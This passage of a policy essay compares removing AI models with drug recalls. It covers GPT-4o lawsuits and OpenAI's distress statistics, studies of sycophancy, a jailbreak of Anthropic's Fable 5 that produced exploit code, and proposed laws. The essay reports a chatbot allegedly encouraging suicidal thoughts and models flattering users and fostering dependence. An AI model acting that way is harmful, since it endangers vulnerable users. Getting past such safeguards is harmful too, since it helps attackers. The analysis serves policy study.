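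The removal was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o stayed available through the company's API, which lets software developers build OpenAI's models into their own products.

### The evidence that chatbots harm users

The lawsuits are similar to the case reports that doctors submit about drugs, but a chat log records what the model wrote, so a court does not have to rely on anyone's memory. The log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Even if the model both told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and encouraged his suicidal thoughts, that would not establish whether he would have lived had he not used it.

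The number of lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots have increased suicides. At roughly the world average rate of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of 900 million people would have about 81,000 a year. If a chatbot raised that number by 1%, there would be about 800 more deaths a year, many times the number of lawsuits. An increase or decrease of that size would be almost impossible to see in national statistics.

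OpenAI's records cover far more people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of the people active in a given week show each kind of warning sign:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number if there are 900 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
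| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |

The last column uses the figure of more than 900 million weekly users from OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Some people appear in more than one row.

These figures show that many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not that it caused their distress. There is no comparison group, and unhappy people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. OpenAI also points out that the estimates are sensitive to errors. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users are planning suicide and that an automated detector finds 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it will report a rate of 0.23%. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will report 0.15%.

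OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. Compared with GPT-4o, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers in conversations about serious mental illness, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. The raters agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI ran the study itself. Still, the study is the clearest published evidence that GPT-4o was worse than an available alternative. OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o to subscribers for another three and a half months.

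A bad answer is a warning sign of harm rather than harm itself. A newer model might give people better answers without making them less likely to come to harm, much as Avandia lowered blood sugar without being shown to protect the heart.

The replacement may have problems too. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the October version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so neither figure reflects ordinary use. But the people OpenAI moved off GPT-4o in August, before it reversed the decision, were not clearly getting a safer model.

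Randomised trials address the problem that people choose whether to use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to nine combinations of text or voice and type of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial could not show whether having one is worse than having none.

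Shorter experiments have tested sycophancy directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers more highly. User ratings are therefore a poor safety test for sycophancy, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

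OpenAI could run a much better study than any outsider, because it already tests new versions on randomly chosen users. It would need about 290,000 people, or about 0.03% of its users, in each group for one week to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth increase in the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal planning. An increase would not necessarily mean the model was doing harm, since a warmer model might lead people to reveal more without making them feel worse. Giving people a version that the company suspects is harmful would also raise the ethical problem that stopped the large Avandia trial.

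Outsiders can check little of this. They can test GPT-4o through the API, but OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse, and a test without that memory would miss the effect. They cannot search the logs or see how often users of each model showed signs of distress. Families can use a relative's chat history, but a court can order OpenAI to hand over more only if someone sues.

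### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government forced the AI developer Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

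Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally.

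That evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same weaknesses and that at least eight other models, including some of Anthropic's older ones, could reproduce the code. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model.

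Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and the government has not published its own account. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thought that reported hacking abilities gave the government's fear of foreign military use a public factual basis.

The legal basis was weaker. The government used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere. It is also doubtful that answering a question over the internet counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives the model. A customer with employees in Canada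 sued on these grounds on 23 June.

The two sides settled the matter in under three weeks, so no court had to decide it. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

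The order influenced other companies. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can hardly refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. An executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the government had still not published its "voluntary framework" for new models by October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

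The government removed Fable 5 within three days although it had no known victims, but no government ordered the removal of GPT-4o, which had dozens of alleged victims. Officials' powers, not the strength of the evidence, explain this difference. Officials could use export controls to act quickly on a threat to national security, but they had no equally quick way to act on a threat to users' mental health.

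### Who has to prove what

Few laws give a government clear authority to remove an AI model. The main one is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and fine the developer for refusing. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk in the EU if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. These powers apply from August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

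California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. This gives officials something like the spontaneous reporting systems used for drugs, but a report does not by itself remove a model from the market.

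The other rules in the table are proposals. In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

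Two bills from July 2026 are also before Congress. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an acceptable level of risk as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models.

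| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission must justify its request; the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer must publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer must publish a safety framework and report incidents |
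| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | The developer must assess risks and accept outside testing; the government could block risky training |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Sets a test that weighs benefits against catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm |

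Anthropic's draft would make a model harder to remove than a drug. US drug law gives officials an emergency power to act before a hearing. It also has a slower route that needs weaker evidence, which the draft lacks, as The Next Web describes it. GPT-4o would fall far short of the draft's test, since even a model that contributed to hundreds of deaths might not count as a catastrophic risk.

Andrew Tutt made an early case for drug-style regulation in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that courts and criminal law would cope badly with harm from complex algorithms, and that an expert agency should review the most dangerous ones before sale. The GPT-4o lawsuits give some support to his first claim. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, more than a year after the Raines sued, the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

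Opponents point to the June withdrawal. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the government's approach "a licensing system in disguise" and objected that officials had acted on verbal evidence with no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic argued that if a narrow way round the safeguards were enough to justify a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models, because nobody can make safeguards perfect. This is a strong objection to that standard of evidence but a weaker one to regulation in general. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process.

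### How far the drug comparison goes

The comparison between drugs and AI models is strongest on control of the data. Merck and GlaxoSmithKline held the trial records that outsiders needed, and OpenAI holds the chat logs. The comparison also applies to harms that are common without the product, because individual cases are hard to attribute to it. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot looks much like other suicides, just as a heart attack in a patient taking Vioxx looked like any other.

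Reliance makes both drugs and chatbots harder to remove, but with chatbots it may also be a sign of harm, because emotional dependence is one of the harms in dispute. A patient's wish to stay on a painkiller such as Vioxx is not a side effect of the drug. Many people wrote to OpenAI in August 2025 because they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and their protests were evidence that the model was useful to them but may also have been evidence that it had harmed them.

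The comparison is weaker on speed. A developer needs only hours to replace or restore a model that runs on its own computers. That makes a mistaken removal less harmful, so by the break-even rule a regulator should need less evidence than for a drug. Fable 5's users got it back after 19 days, whereas Avandia never recovered from its restrictions.

Removing a model that people can download may be impossible. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone with a copy can go on using it. A regulator could at most limit new downloads or the services that run the model, and US courts may not allow even that. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government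 limited room to regulate such models. Because a developer can withdraw a hosted model if a suspicion turns out to be right but cannot recall a downloadable one, it is reasonable to ask for much more evidence of safety before the weights are published.

Models also change faster than researchers can study them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. A chatbot trial as long as VIGOR, the 14-month Vioxx trial, could outlast the product it tested. GPT-5.1, for example, came out after August 2025 and had left ChatGPT by 11 March 2026. The developer could then say, perhaps correctly, that the trial's results no longer applied.

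That reply would be less convincing if researchers studied a feature shared by many versions, such as sycophancy or memory of past conversations. French regulators had good evidence against two drugs closely related to Mediator and failed to apply it to Mediator. A regulator could avoid this mistake by presuming that a harm found in one version exists in the next until the developer tests for it.

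Drugs and AI models differ most on catastrophic risks. Every delay in the drug cases began after someone had been hurt, and regulators could count heart attacks while they argued. If a model might help someone shut down a power grid, the first case could be the disaster. Evidence has to come from near misses and tests of what the model can do, and people will disagree about what these imply, as Anthropic and the government did over the Amazon report. Waiting for more cases, sometimes reasonable with a drug, would make no sense here. But a rule that lets officials act on predictions alone needs other checks, because almost any capable model could do serious harm in some imagined situation.

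### Options for a disputed model

A developer could agree in advance on what would trigger a model's removal. For example, it could promise to stop offering a model to new users if independent clinicians found that it gave undesired answers in crisis conversations at least 1.5 times as often as an available alternative. GPT-4o would have met that threshold in October 2025 in all three categories OpenAI measured. For hacking, Anthropic is drafting a scale with other companies for scoring each way around a model's safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

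The obvious objection is that the companies would write their own triggers. Triggers also cover only the harms someone has thought of. OpenAI, for example, had no sycophancy test in April 2025. Triggers should therefore supplement a regulator's judgement rather than replace it.

Outside researchers could search chat logs the way the FDA searches medical records through Sentinel. The company would run the researchers' program and return only totals. This could show whether signs of distress were more common with one model than another after allowing for differences between users. But conversations are even more private than insurance claims, and linking them to deaths would require identifying the users. A first step that avoids this would be to require companies to publish figures like OpenAI's separately for each model, using a method an auditor can check.

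While the evidence is in dispute, temporarily restricting a model is often better than removing it or leaving it unchanged. Within days, a developer can close the model to new users or minors, turn off its memory, or send risky conversations to another model, as OpenAI has done with distressed users. Someone outside the company should check that such measures work, since the detector that reroutes conversations will miss some risky ones.

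Governments could have a similar power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. It wants these safeguards because it fears a president could use the power to punish a company or help its competitor. That risk is greater for chatbots than for most drugs, because a government might also want to influence what chatbots tell people about politics. Publishing the evidence would be the best protection, though if the evidence concerned hacking, some details would have to stay secret until companies had fixed the weaknesses.

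If a model has to be removed, its users may need time and help. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before it retired GPT-4o. A staged removal could start by closing the model to new users, as Canada did for new patients with the drug Tavneos. It could also include a warning inside the conversation, a way to save past chats and a referral to human support for people who seem distressed. But if the model is harmful, the people most attached to it may be in the most danger, and a long transition would keep them exposed. A reasonable compromise would be a transition of a few weeks, with risky conversations going to another model from the first day.

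Any temporary measure also needs a date on which someone must decide whether to end it, extend it or make it permanent. Without one, a restriction can become a ban that nobody has justified, and a promise to study the problem can become a reason to do nothing, as happened with Mediator. Ninety days would be long enough for a company to run a randomised comparison on its own users. The restriction should continue if the company has not produced the data by then, and lapse if the government has not published its reasons.
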